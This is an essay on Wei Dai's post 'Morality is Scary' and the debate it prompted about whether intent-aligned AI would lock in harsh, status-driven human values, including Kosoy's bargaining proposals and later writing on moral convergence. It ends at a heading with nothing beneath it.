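# Wei Dai's "Morality is Scary": the worry that aligned AI would amplify harsh or status-driven human values

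## The 2021 post and the argument it makes

"Morality is Scary" is a short essay that Wei Dai published in 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI safety. Dai is a computer engineer who has written on AI safety and philosophy for many years. Most of the essay consists of two quotations. Dai argues that most people absorb their moral views while competing for status rather than reasoning their way to them, and that an AI that faithfully served such people could produce a terrible future. Much AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from pursuing goals that nobody wanted, while Dai worries about what happens if that research succeeds.

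### Intent alignment and the reliance on reflection

Intent alignment means that an AI tries to do what the person or group it serves wants, whether or not what they want is good. An intent-aligned AI working for a cruel person would try to carry out cruel wishes. Researchers who know this often expect the problem to be solved later, because people with capable AI that does what they ask will have the safety and time to work out what they ought to want.

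Two well-known proposals build on that expectation. About twenty years ago, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had grown together further. The other proposal is the long reflection, a period in which a safe civilization works out its values before doing anything irreversible. In the long reflection, living people would do the reasoning, while under coherent extrapolated volition an AI would estimate where people would end up. That estimate would still start from the values and habits of thought that people actually have.

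Both rest on a view in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true independently of what anyone thinks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this view "idealizing subjectivism" in his June 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*. It holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after some process of idealization, such as learning all the relevant facts. This allows people to be wrong about their own values even if there are no moral facts independent of what people think. One of Carlsmith's examples is Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would drop it if she knew that her passion came from a wish to impress a friend and fit in with her peers. Dai doubts that most people would give up their status-driven values on reflection, as Betty would.

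### The ghost and the virtue game

Dai's first quotation comes from that same essay by Carlsmith, who imagines a ghost of himself that leaves his body, travels anywhere in space and time with unlimited patience, and replays history with variables changed. The ghost sees how small a part of the world he is, and other people's lives are vivid to it. If the ghost would say "don't", Carlsmith would be inclined to listen. Dai cites this as an example of someone who suspects he is confused about morality and wants to reason his way to something better. Dai thinks only a small fraction of humanity is like this, chiefly moral philosophers and alignment researchers, though many of those researchers assume that people in general are.

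Carlsmith is an extreme case of the type because he doubts even the method he uses to question his values. His essay argues against giving any idealized self final authority, and says that if his ghosts became alien enough, he would have to decide for himself whether to keep deferring to them.

The second, much longer quotation comes from *The Status Game* (2021), a popular book in which the journalist Will Storr argues that people everywhere compete for status through dominance, virtue and success. In the passage Dai chose, Storr treats morality as a virtue game in which people display goodness and receive status in return. He approves of this because status is the "bribe" that gets people to put others' interests ahead of their own. He thinks people evolved with only a few vague instructions, such as to appear virtuous and to favor their own group, and that each culture imagines the rest.

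Storr's examples come from different cultures and different times. The Malagasy of Madagascar have taboos against eating blind hens and against sleeping facing west. The Marind of New Guinea initiated adolescent boys through sex with older men. Among the Moose of West Africa, parents give a teenage girl to a married man who abducts her and forces her to have sex, and the psychologist David Buss reports that everyone concerned, including the girl, judges the gift virtuous. Marie Stopes, the British birth control campaigner whom readers of *The Guardian* voted Woman of the Millennium, was an antisemite who wanted to stop people she considered unfit from having children. Gandhi wrote contemptuously of black Africans while protesting against British treatment of Indians. Storr ends with the writer Arthur Koestler, who joined the Communist Party in 1931 and felt that every question now had an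 answer.

These cases show that moral codes differ enormously and that people who live by a code feel sure of it, but not that competition for status produced the codes. A taboo on blind hens could spread just as well through imitation or fear. Storr supports the link to status partly with research, and two of the studies he mentions are worth tracing.

### Two of Storr's studies

Storr cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous, as a sign that givers want credit. But "anonymous" has a special meaning in transplant medicine. *Living Non-Directed Organ Donation* (2015), from HRSA, the US health agency that oversees transplantation, lists the word as another term for "non-directed" donation, in which the donor does not name a recipient. Herbert's *Extraordinary Altruism* describes a similar usage in American transplant records, where an altruistic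 kidney donor is someone who gives to an anonymous stranger. Of 39,217 Americans who received a kidney or liver in 2024, 7,022 got it from a living donor, and *Attitudes towards living organ donation*, a 2025 survey paper, notes that most living donors give to a particular person they know. Gifts to strangers are therefore rare, and donors who give to someone they know can hardly hide it from that person.

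So the 31 may well be people who gave an organ to a stranger, which would make them the most selfless donors in the sample. I infer this from how the field uses the word, and the study behind the figure may have used it differently. Even a true count of hidden donors would be a weak test of Storr's claim. Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak, whose argument Nautilus recounts, hold that donations are "never fully anonymous" because a few people usually find out, and they think all the better of the donor. A 2004 study in the *Journal of Public Economics* would have given Storr stronger evidence. According to Live Science's *Why people give anonymously*, it found that people gave more when the organizers publicized donors' names, and that they seldom chose anonymity when it was available.

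In the other study Storr describes, people were more likely to believe God could change the laws of physics than moral facts. This matches Reinecke and Horne's *Immutable morality* (2018). In two experiments, they asked participants whether moral, logical and physical facts could change at all, and whether God could change them. Participants thought God could bring about physically impossible events, and even logically impossible ones, but could not make certain wrong acts right. The paper's example of an obvious moral truth is that killing someone just for pleasure is wrong.

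This supports Storr's comparison, but only for some moral facts, and the wrongness of killing for fun is very different from a taboo on blind hens. The finding is also less stable than Storr's sentence suggests. *People's (inconsistent) attitudes about foundational moral beliefs*, a conference abstract by the same researchers from the same year, reported that people call basic moral truths unalterable and also say that God could alter them, whatever their own religion. *Children Deny That God Could Change Morality*, a follow-up with 129 American children, found that children treat widely shared moral rules as beyond God's power to change, but increasingly see controversial ones as changeable as they get older. Moss et al. (2025), in *Cognition*, describe earlier research in which people judged some moral issues objective and others relative.

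Storr's statement that people treat moral beliefs as "universal and absolute" is therefore too strong. This matters for Dai's argument because people seem least absolute about contested issues, where one would expect the fiercest competition over virtue. It eases the worry only slightly, though, because a person can regard a question as relative and still not want to reconsider their own answer.

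There is good evidence that status shapes moral behavior, and that other motives do too. In a chapter of Cheng, Tracy and Anderson (2014), *The Psychology of Social Status*, Sara Kafashan, Adam Sparks and two colleagues conclude that people across the globe use generosity to gain status. They also list other reasons to help: the recipient is kin, or will repay the favor, or matters to the helper's own welfare, or others will punish a refusal. These other motives don't refute Dai's argument, which requires competition for status to be strong enough to distort what people value, but not to be the only source of their values.

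### How a virtue runs away

The post relies mostly on Storr to explain the mechanism. Dai described it more exactly in a later draft, *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, posted as a comment on LessWrong. In his account, people start competing over some random or historically contingent part of human motivation, and those who display more of it gain status. As others catch up, a display that once impressed everyone becomes the least a decent person can do, and anyone who wants to stand out must go further. The result can look absurd to outsiders, but Dai writes that to the participants it "feels like moral progress".

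The potlatch, a feast among the Kwakiutl of Vancouver Island, has this structure. Kafashan and her co-authors describe how a chief gives away canoes and blankets to other tribes, and how a rival chief must then hold a feast at least as expensive or lose prestige. The contest has no built-in stopping point. Turner (2021), in *How to win the virtue game*, a review of Storr's book, makes the same point about individuals: for Storr, the pursuit of status has no end, and people who have plenty of it usually want more. Storr also thinks that abolishing a hierarchy does little to help. In an interview with The Art of Manliness, he argued that people who lose one status game find another, and that players also earn standing by enforcing the group's rules and punishing those who break them. Seeking status in this last way can make a contest in virtue cruel.

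Dai's example is filial piety in China, the duty to honor and care for one's parents. This duty grew more and more demanding, until people held someone up as a moral exemplar for cutting off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. The example is more telling than Dai makes it, because Confucian teaching on filial piety also says that a person inherits their body from their parents and must not harm it. Kang et al. (2025) quote this principle in a paper on organ donation in South Korea. If the principle is part of filial piety, then people competing to show that virtue were admired for an act it forbade.

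Dai had raised similar worries in an October 2019 comment about virtue signaling, the display of moral commitment to gain standing, and the economist Timur Kuran's idea of preference falsification, in which people publicly profess what they do not privately believe. Until then, Dai had hoped that if the world could coordinate to delay advanced AI, humanity could take centuries or millennia to get its values right. That hope assumed that philosophers would gradually make progress and converge. Recent cultural change in the United States suggested to Dai that morality instead changes through "poorly understood but apparently quite unstable dynamics". Dai's father, who had lived through China's Cultural Revolution, used to warn that another could come, and Dai no longer thought it crazy to expect one in the West.

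Another commenter disagreed, arguing that rich societies move in predictable directions, such as turning against slavery, torture and racism and accepting gay rights, and that a few years of political fervor are weak evidence about the long run. Dai answered that Russia and China adopted communism while very poor, and proposed a rough model. In this model, social media and a decline in perceived external threats relative to internal ones encourage virtue signaling, which spirals once it passes some threshold. Which virtue gets amplified depends on history and is hard to predict. Dai offered no test of this conjecture, but also gave a second reply that does not depend on it. Even if periods of moral fervor do pass and the long-term trend resumes, a society in the middle of one that could build a superintelligent AI would be tempted to do so at once and fix its current values in place, which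 would keep the fervor from passing. Fixing values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them is called lock-in.

### The argument in steps

Dai never set the argument out formally. Put together from the post and Dai's comments, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Most people get their moral convictions through competition for status, and few of them suspect that they are confused about morality.
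2. What they compete over depends on historical accident, and competition can push it to an extreme.
3. An intent-aligned AI would help people get what they want, and many would want help in holding more firmly to the morality they already have.
4. With help that powerful, accidental values could become permanent and could shape much of the universe.
5. People can be mistaken about what they value or should value, so a future built on accidental values can be a disaster even if its inhabitants approve of it.
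6. Solving intent alignment is therefore not enough to secure a good future.

The first two premises are empirical claims about psychology and history. The third combines the definition of intent alignment with a prediction about what people will ask for. The fourth is a forecast about technology, and only the fifth is philosophical.

The first premise contains two claims, and the second matters more to the argument. Betty got her cause from her friends but would give it up if she learned this. If most people resembled her, reflection would still correct the problem even if nearly all morality came from status. Storr's cases and studies bear mainly on where moral beliefs come from and how certain they feel. Later survey evidence is more informative about whether people would revise those beliefs after careful thought.

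Dai supplied the third premise in the comments rather than the post, after a reader pointed out that people with an aligned superintelligence could still change their minds, so a poor start might improve over time. Dai asked what would happen if people told the AI to make them better, when part of being better, to them, is "having fewer doubts" about what they already believe. An obedient AI would then remove the doubts that make correction possible, at the person's sincere request. Dai thought that, on the status account, such requests should be expected from anyone whose status game does not reward "doing philosophy", which seems to be most people. Koestler's conversion fits this prediction, since relief from doubt was a large part of what the Party gave him. Carlsmith had already noticed the same possibility, writing that some people might endorse a way of idealizing themselves that locks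 in certain beliefs very early, and so settle permanently into ignorance or self-deception.

Nobody knows how often people would ask for this. Someone who wants fewer doubts may also want to be right. An AI that tries to do what its user wants would then have to weigh the two wishes against each other, and intent alignment alone does not specify how.

People who believe in objective moral facts will find the fifth premise easy to accept, but it does not require such facts. Idealizing subjectivism also allows that people can be wrong about their own values. One reader of Dai's draft, who rejects moral realism, shared the concern, arguing that there are bad ways to reflect even if there is no single correct endpoint. Dai complains in the draft that some researchers instead reason that because there are no moral facts, people cannot be wrong about their own values, and so giving them power is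 fine.

### What Dai was afraid of

The post closes with two hedged sentences. In the first, Dai doubts that solving the alignment problem, at least in some versions of it, would by itself prevent astronomical waste or astronomical suffering. In the second, Dai writes that "a part of me" is more scared of many futures with alignment solved than of a future with a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of a misaligned AI, which kills everyone in the process of turning everything into something worthless.

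Dai explained in the comments that the frightened parts of him were the selfish part and the part that leans toward negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most. A dead universe contains no suffering, but Dai suggested that people with godlike power might simulate their enemies to punish them, or simulate low-status people to lord it over them. This explanation is narrower than the claim that aligned AI would be worse than extinction, which is how readers can easily interpret the post.

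Dai also had a separate, utilitarian worry that an aligned future might waste most of its potential. Dai conceded that a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, would probably prefer almost any aligned future to paperclips. But Dai guessed that even a fairly benign outcome, in which an AI builds each person a private utopia, might lie about midway between paperclips and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. If the paperclip future is worth 1 and the best future 10<sup>40</sup>, that midpoint is 10<sup>20</sup>, which is vastly more than 1 but only one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the best. Dai gave significant credence to something like utilitarianism being right, without claiming to be a utilitarian, and wanted a future that would not be a huge disappointment if it was.

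Dai makes the comparison more bluntly in the later draft, writing that giving godlike powers to unreflective people whose values drift could easily lead to catastrophes "on par with takeover by unaligned AIs", because in both cases nearly random values would shape the universe.

Dai offers a remedy only in the replies to the post, where he mentions solving metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go well or badly) and building AI that encourages people to reflect.

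## The first replies: separate utopias, bargaining and cautious AI

LessWrong's *Ethics & Morality* index page lists 116 comments under Dai's post. The most developed objection came from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment. She thought that Dai had misdescribed where values come from, and that a well-designed AI could give people with clashing values a tolerable future without changing anybody's mind.

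### Whether anyone stands outside the status game

Dai's post contrasts people who reason about morality with people who compete over it. Kosoy replied that nearly everyone's morality comes from something like a status game, and that moral philosophers merely belong to a tribe that awards status for different things. Dai agreed at once, and in another comment described LessWrong as a place where people gain status by pointing out that others have not been careful or skeptical enough. Dai thought its members had "lucked into the One True Form of Moral Progress".

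The concession weakens the argument only slightly, since the argument requires only that some games reward finding mistakes and most do not. But it means the reflective minority depends on its own game continuing to reward finding mistakes. Dai worried that AI might disrupt that game too, once everyone has AI advisers. A philosopher whose adviser can produce an impressive argument for any position could gain standing without getting closer to the truth.

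Kosoy's second, more radical claim was that people's values are "to a large extent genetic and immutable" rather than products of reasoning or competition. She held that status games determine only which values people pretend to have. She defined a person's true values as those by whose standard the person looks most like a rational agent. She thought most people's true values include some concern for the happiness of others, though much more for some people than for others. If she is right, the runaway contests in virtue are largely pretense, and an AI that could tell true values from professed ones would serve something more stable.

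Dai had not met this theory before and asked why anyone should believe it. Kosoy had considered writing it up but had not done so. She pointed to Robin Hanson's work on signaling, Julian Jaynes's theory of consciousness and Yudkowsky's idea of "belief in belief", in which people believe they believe something because they think they should. She called this "vague gesturing", and it is weak support for a claim that would remove much of Dai's problem. The theory also fits poorly with the most extreme cases, such as people who cut off their own flesh to make broth for a sick parent, because that is a lot to suffer for a pretense. Perhaps status matters that much to them, but then it is one of their true values, and an AI that serves it has to supply people for them to outrank. Dai added that people's innate concern for others had not stopped them from committing atrocities in the name of morality,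 and Kosoy agreed.

### A private utopia for each person

Kosoy suggested a lower bound on how well things could go. The AI would build every person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wants, and people who agree on a utopia could share it. Some of these utopias would be poor by utilitarian standards, but she much preferred them to a universe of paperclips.

The idea is attractive because nobody has to win the argument about morality. Kosoy was wary of any system that gives majority opinion more power than this, because most people might, for example, be disgusted by gay sex and prefer that it not happen anywhere. She would rather put up with distant things she disapproves of than let other people control her life. She also suspected that people care little about what happens far away, even when they say they care a lot.

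Dai doubted that isolation would suit people who spend so much of their lives competing for status. Kosoy answered that the AI could create other people to live in each utopia. That would relieve the isolation, but the created people could become the victims Dai feared. Kosoy expected a rule against simulating existing people without their consent. She accepted that a utopia's owner could still create low-status people to lord it over, and conceded that this could be bad.

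Kosoy's tentative sketch of her own utopia shows how ordinary the wish for high status is. Interesting things happen there, some of them bad, but there is no true death or eternal torture. She plays a leading part, and to the extent that not everyone can have high status, she is among those who do, so others must rank lower. Their lives could still be pleasant, but only because Kosoy would limit how bad things can get. Other people might not set that limit, since later surveys found that some want wrongdoers to suffer forever.

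Dai complained that private utopias might waste nearly all of the future's potential. Kosoy replied, "But, tbh, who cares?" She is not a utilitarian and doubted that anyone honestly is. She argued that a utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill her and everyone she loved, since their atoms could be used to make happier minds. She would treat a project to build such an AI as an enemy if there were a half-decent chance of something better. Dai was not proposing such an AI and would be frightened of it too, and only wanted to leave room for whatever values a long period of reasoning might lead to.

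Kosoy was moderately sure of her own values, and more sure that they were close enough to most people's for compromise to be better than a fight. She argued that if everyone turned out to be utilitarian, a compromise between them would produce a universe that utilitarians like. Dai asked what would happen if Kosoy turned out to be utilitarian but most people did not, or if most people would have become utilitarian in a world without AI but not in one with it. Kosoy answered that an AI that disrupts a person's reflection, or helps too little with it, has already failed that person. That would be a problem of aligning AI with a single user, which comes before any conflict between people's moralities.

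Dai found this reasonable, and it does make part of the worry a problem for alignment research again. The hard case is still the person who sincerely asks the AI to reduce their doubts, because nothing has gone wrong by that person's own standards.

Another commenter hoped that people would start in mediocre private utopias and gradually move toward "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much well-being as possible. The commenter believed that well-being is objective and measurable, and that no deep fact separates one person's future experiences from another's. If so, even a selfish person should want utilitronium, and an aligned AI would tell them so if they asked. It could also offer them a small taste. But the commenter acknowledged that a few people in charge of the AI might censor questions about ethics because the answers scared them. The hope also depends on three contested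 philosophical claims, and Dai's worry still applies if people would rather not hear the answers.

### Bargaining over one hated person

Kosoy told Dai that at least the selfish part of him had nothing to fear as long as he was one of the AI's "customers". Dai asked why that would be true if a large bloc of people wanted to simulate a person, X, to punish them, and only X and a few others objected. He suggested that the compromise might then protect everyone except X from being simulated.

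Kosoy's answer used bargaining theory. Each user of the AI has a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is for that user, and the AI looks for an outcome that all of them can accept. The disagreement point, which is what happens if there is no agreement, is everyone's death. Kosoy thought this was a natural choice if the alternative to an aligned AI is a paperclip maximizer. Bargaining from this point guarantees each user an outcome no worse for them than everyone's death, but how much better depends on the bargaining rule.

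An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Let *p* be the severity of X's punishment, from 0 to 1. X's utility is 1 − *p*. A million other people each have utility 1 + 0.0001*p*, because they enjoy X's punishment very slightly. Death gives everyone a utility of 0.

Nash bargaining picks the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is (1 − *p*) multiplied by a million copies of (1 + 0.0001*p*). It is largest where 1/(1 − *p*) = 100/(1 + 0.0001*p*), which gives *p* ≈ 0.99. X ends up barely better off than dead so that a million people can each have a tiny pleasure. With 20,000 enemies instead of a million, *p* would be about one half, and with 10,000 or fewer it would be 0. Kosoy had acknowledged that Nash bargaining could go badly for infamous people whom millions want to hurt.

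Kosoy preferred the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives every party the same share of its best possible gain. X's best possible gain is 1, and each enemy's is 1.0001. Setting 1 − *p* equal to (1 + 0.0001*p*)/1.0001 gives *p* ≈ 0.0001, however many enemies there are. She warned that very unequal maximum payoffs might upset this result, and they can. If a single enemy values X's full punishment as much as being alive, the enemy's utility is 1 + *p*. Kalai-Smorodinsky then sets *p* at one third, while the Nash rule sets it at zero.

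Kosoy then improved the scheme with what she called a "denosing" operator, after "nosy" preferences about how other people live. It evaluates a user's utility as if all other users' experiences were already as that user would like them. In symbols, if *x<sub>i</sub>* stands for user *i*'s own experiences, *x*<sub>−*i*</sub> for everyone else's, and *y* for anything people care about that nobody observes directly, then

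(*D<sub>i</sub>u*)(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *x*<sub>−*i*</sub>, *y*) = max<sub>*x*′</sub> *u*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *x*′, *y*).

The operator takes the maximum over all the experiences that other users might have. The user's score is therefore calculated as if other people were living the lives the user would most like them to have, so what really happens to those people no longer affects it.

The AI bargains in two rounds. The first uses the denosed utilities, with death as the disagreement point. Each enemy of X now has a utility of 1.0001 whatever happens to X, so only X's utility depends on *p*, and the result is *p* = 0. The second round uses everyone's real utilities, with the first round's outcome as the disagreement point. X already has a utility of 1 and would lose by accepting any punishment, so *p* stays at 0 no matter how many enemies X has or how strongly they hate X.

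The second round is meant to let people trade. Suppose something in Alice's utopia adds 1 to her utility but takes 3 from Bob's, because he hates knowing about it, and something in Bob's utopia does the same in reverse. The first round leaves both in place. In the second, Alice and Bob can agree to remove both, so each loses 1 and regains 3, for a net gain of 2.

This is a good answer to Dai's question about X, but it does less for anyone who was not alive when the AI launched. Kosoy counts only people alive at that time as users, because the AI can reliably identify only existing people and only their agreement is needed to launch it. The welfare of anyone created later counts to the extent that users care about it. If X were a character the AI had created for somebody's utopia, X's term would drop out of the calculation, and *p* would be 1 unless enough users objected.

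One commenter also asked what would happen if 90% of users wanted future people to have a say in a continuing bargain, while 10% refused to give up any of their own influence. Kosoy replied that, roughly speaking, the 10% would keep 10% of the power forever, and she thought this was an acceptable concession to get their agreement. Dai thought it would partially lock in whatever values that group happened to hold at launch.

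### Copies, outliers and lawyers

The same commenter found a gap in the protection of X. An enemy might want an experience that contains X's suffering in such detail that having the experience means running a copy of X. If people are free to choose their own experiences, the first round allows this, and X can't prevent it in the second. If the copy counts as a user, however, the enemy could get the opposite of what they wanted. In the commenter's example, someone who wants to experience Hitler suffering instead has to experience Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

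Kosoy hoped that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she was developing, would allow a version of denosing that forbids running other users' minds. A wish to watch X suffer could then be "satisfied" by almost any experience, since X's enemy could interpret anything as a simulation of X. She admitted that the theory still had a bigger unsolved problem. The commenter wondered whether an enemy could get around the restriction by asking for strong evidence that the sufferer really was X. Forbidding all such references to other people might also rule out many experiences that both sides want, and the exchange ended without settling this.

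A second difficulty is that one person can prevent a bargain. An antinatalist, who thinks it better that nobody exist, might sincerely regard everyone's death as the best outcome. No agreement can then improve on the disagreement point for that person, so everyone dies. Kosoy at first proposed filtering out such outliers, and a commenter asked by what rule. Another suggestion was that extreme views might correlate with low intelligence. The commenter expected the opposite for antinatalism, since people tend to reach it by thinking, and thought intelligence could lead people to strange moral conclusions as easily as sensible ones.

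Denosing reduces the need for a filter because it removes a user's wishes about other users' experiences from the first round. For the remaining hard cases, Kosoy offered a stronger version that also ignores the user's wishes about *y*. The AI cannot apply this version to everybody, because then nobody's preferences would determine *y*. Applying it to anyone too willing to let everyone die could mean ignoring the wishes of altruists who fear vast suffering. Kosoy was comfortable doing this to negative utilitarians who would stick to their principles, and thought there were few of them. But a leaning toward negative utilitarianism was part of what had frightened Dai, so the scheme might discount the wishes of some of the people most worried about its victims.

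All of this assumes that the AI knows what people want, but users would have reason to misstate their preferences. Kosoy proposed giving each user an "AI lawyer" that bargains as well as possible on the user's behalf, so that nobody gains by lying to their lawyer or by being a cleverer negotiator. Dai pointed out that the lawyers would still gain by lying to the system. A lawyer can claim that an outcome its client would accept is worse than death, which removes that outcome from the possible agreements and pushes the bargain toward something the client likes better.

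In the Nash example, suppose X's lawyer reports a utility of 1 − 20*p*, as if any punishment above 0.05 were worse than death. The million enemies then get *p* ≈ 0.04 instead of 0.99. But if their lawyers claim that their clients would rather die than see X get less than 0.5, no outcome satisfies everyone and the whole population dies. Dai argued that each lawyer would keep exaggerating until the added risk of failure balanced the expected benefit, so the chance that everyone dies could not be zero. He compared this to an AI race, in which each party ignores most of the danger it imposes on the others. Making failure less deadly would not stop the lying, because lawyers who knew the real penalty was mild would lie more.

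Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were "not a very satisfactory solution" and listed alternatives, such as having the AI inspect uploaded minds, building perfect lie detectors, or learning people's preferences from data recorded before they had any reason to lie to the AI. She wondered whether a lie detector could catch self-deception. Her own theory of values makes that doubt serious. If people have always pretended to hold values for status, and half believe the pretense, then the earlier data contains the same distortion.

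### An AI that holds back

Another commenter proposed postponing the question of values. The AI would optimize only where human values are relatively well understood and would avoid strange, high-impact situations, even if that meant astronomical waste. Meanwhile people would keep working out what they value, and the AI would stay open to correction as they learned more. The commenter called this "anti-goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize hard for it. The restraint could range from a maximum at which the AI does nothing, as if someone had pressed its stop button, to a minimum at which it is a dangerous optimizer. People could relax the restraint as their understanding improved.

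This fits Dai's worry better than private utopias do, because it does not treat today's preferences as final. If the restraint holds and reflection continues, mistakes in the AI's current understanding of human values need not matter in the long run. Dai found the idea interesting and new, but remained skeptical. The commenter had given the preference for lower existential risk as an example of a well-understood value. Dai replied that even this is poorly understood if existential risk includes the corruption of values, their premature lock-in, and other major decisions that depend on hard philosophical questions. To avoid locking in bad values, an AI has to distinguish a society that is improving its morals from one caught up in a virtue contest, which people inside the contest cannot reliably do themselves.

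If an AI stays open to correction, someone also has to decide what to correct. In a separate exchange, a commenter used the post's own argument to raise this problem with Dai. The commenter said that even if researchers somehow gave an AI the right answers to the philosophical questions, the public might press for changes that replaced them with wrong ones.

A later LessWrong reviewer thought the post raised a very important question but stopped too soon. The reviewer wanted either a concrete scenario in which the future goes badly because people succeeded in making AI moral, or a simple model of how a society with aligned AI would deliberate about morality and how that could systematically lead to dystopia. The reviewer recommended leaving the post out of the site's selection and including a different one, along with Dai's exchange in the comments. The complaint is fair. Dai's replies supply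 only parts of a scenario, such as the simulated enemies and the request for fewer doubts. Kosoy's bargaining scheme could count as a model, but it takes people's preferences as given, while Dai's argument is about how people form them and whether they would ever revise them.

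## How harsh people's moral views are, and whether reflection would change them

Dai's argument is much weaker if people would drop their harsh or accidental values after thinking carefully. Between 2022 and 2026, several writers argued about whether they would. The early arguments relied on general claims about human nature, while later ones could draw on a survey about eternal torture.

### The case for convergence

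Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, was more hopeful in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He argued that whoever builds the first extremely powerful AI should not use it to lock in their own morals, or those of their company, their nation or present-day humanity. He thought it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had locked in theirs. He also thought it should not matter much who builds the AI, because a good procedure would lead people with different starting points to much the same future.

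A critic in the comments called Soares's claim false, since nothing guarantees that all human values will converge. Another commenter defended Soares, arguing that human brains are very similar and that moral views have already converged a great deal, even though modern life is far from the conditions in which humans evolved. The commenter added that people whose values still conflict can trade, and that most of what people want concerns their own lives, so they can live differently in a universe with abundant resources. The commenter expected people to agree about slavery, and didn't mind if they still disagreed about chocolate and vanilla ice cream.

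Religion is a harder case. The commenter thought Catholicism would not survive reflection, because it is false and believers have to avoid certain simple, true thoughts to keep believing it. That may be true of believers who follow an argument wherever it leads, but those who count unshaken faith as a virtue may want to avoid such thoughts and could ask an aligned AI to help them have fewer doubts. Dai predicted that people would make this request.

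The critic compared moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, an analogy borrowed from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then separate. Similarly, moral theories agree about everyday cases but disagree about the strange choices that very advanced technology would offer. The critic added that there are many ways to extrapolate even one person's values, and that whoever picks the method influences the result. A third commenter suggested that people might agree to avoid futures where their moral theories diverge. If every extreme future looks repugnant on reflection, they have a reason not to build any of them. This would help with Dai's worry only if hardly anyone finds an extreme future attractive.

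### Carlsmith's argument from fragile value

*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, January 2024) examines the assumption of convergence. It begins with Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a powerful enough pursuit of a goal only slightly different from human values would produce an almost worthless future. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. The usual explanation is a version of Goodhart's law. Two goals can lead to similar choices among the options people normally face, but a powerful optimizer searches a far larger set, and the option that scores highest on the slightly wrong goal may have little value by the right one.

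Carlsmith pointed out that this explanation does not depend on anything specific to AI, and that it applies however small the difference in goals. People's goals differ too. Some of his friends would accept a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or of pleasant simulations, which Yudkowsky counts as ruined futures. Classical and negative utilitarians often think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would seek nothingness. Even two classical utilitarians might have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might regard the other's universe as wasted.

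One possible answer is that all these people would agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith called this hypothesis "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended". Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's values to go astray when it reflects, because without moral facts only consistency and the AI's starting point limit where it ends up. The same reasoning applies to people. Taken to its conclusion, it implies that we should trust nobody else with the future, and not even our own later selves, since even reading a book could change our values.

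Carlsmith did not accept that conclusion. He thought many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and he found several of the premises questionable, including the fragility of human values. On fragility, he quoted a comparison with faces. A face stops looking human without a nose, but AI systems that learn from photographs of faces almost never leave the nose out. He also suspected that much of the trouble comes from imagining any single agent with total power. People with different values live together today partly because none of them can impose their values on everyone else.

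Some commenters questioned whether different values lead to ruin. One imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food and doesn't care whether anyone else goes hungry. Their goals all differ, but they would all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. Another commenter argued that people pursuing ordinary aims don't tend to make others worse off, even by the standards those others would hold on reflection, because most people care about each other to some extent. The same commenter said things might be very different if one person became dictator of the universe.

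A further reply is that even that need not be a disaster, because what Alice wants may include Bob's getting what he wants. If so, giving Alice more power does not set them against each other, however unusual Bob's wishes are. This argument requires those in power to keep caring about what others want, but it does not require people to converge. It fails for anyone who wants other people to suffer.

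### Why better advice may not bring agreement

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill ask whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what is good and act on it. They think present agreement is weak evidence that this would happen. People agree about health and wealth because these help with almost any goal, so the agreement may end once technology supplies them in abundance. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Like two walkers who are still close together ten metres from the same starting point but could be far apart after a hundred miles, they could come to disagree much more as they reflect further.

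Pressure to conform can also produce what looks like convergence. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The example is mixed evidence for Dai's worry, because it shows that even a sacred commitment can change within a few generations, but outside power did more to cause the change than anyone's reasoning did.

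Moorhouse and MacAskill give past moral progress only slightly more weight. People today judge history by modern values, so it is bound to look like progress to them. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they could fade when human labor no longer has economic value. Many past victories also came from mistreated groups speaking up for themselves. Farmed chickens cannot do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

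AI advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and clear errors of reasoning, which might remove much disagreement. But politicians today choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would reject reflection on the good as senseless, expect it not to change their views, or find their more reflective selves undesirably alien. This is close to Dai's claim that few people suspect they are confused about morality. Like Dai, they present this as their judgment, not as something they have measured.

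The essay's main argument applies whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, they are probably so strange that people who learned them might not want to act on them. If there are none, people with different starting points have little reason to end up with exactly the same values. The essay is more optimistic about trade between people who still disagree. MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5 to 10%.

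This standard is very demanding because it requires people to agree on nearly the best possible future. People who could never agree on that might still all agree that nobody should suffer forever. Dai's fear of cruelty depends on how many people would reject even that.

### A survey about creating hell

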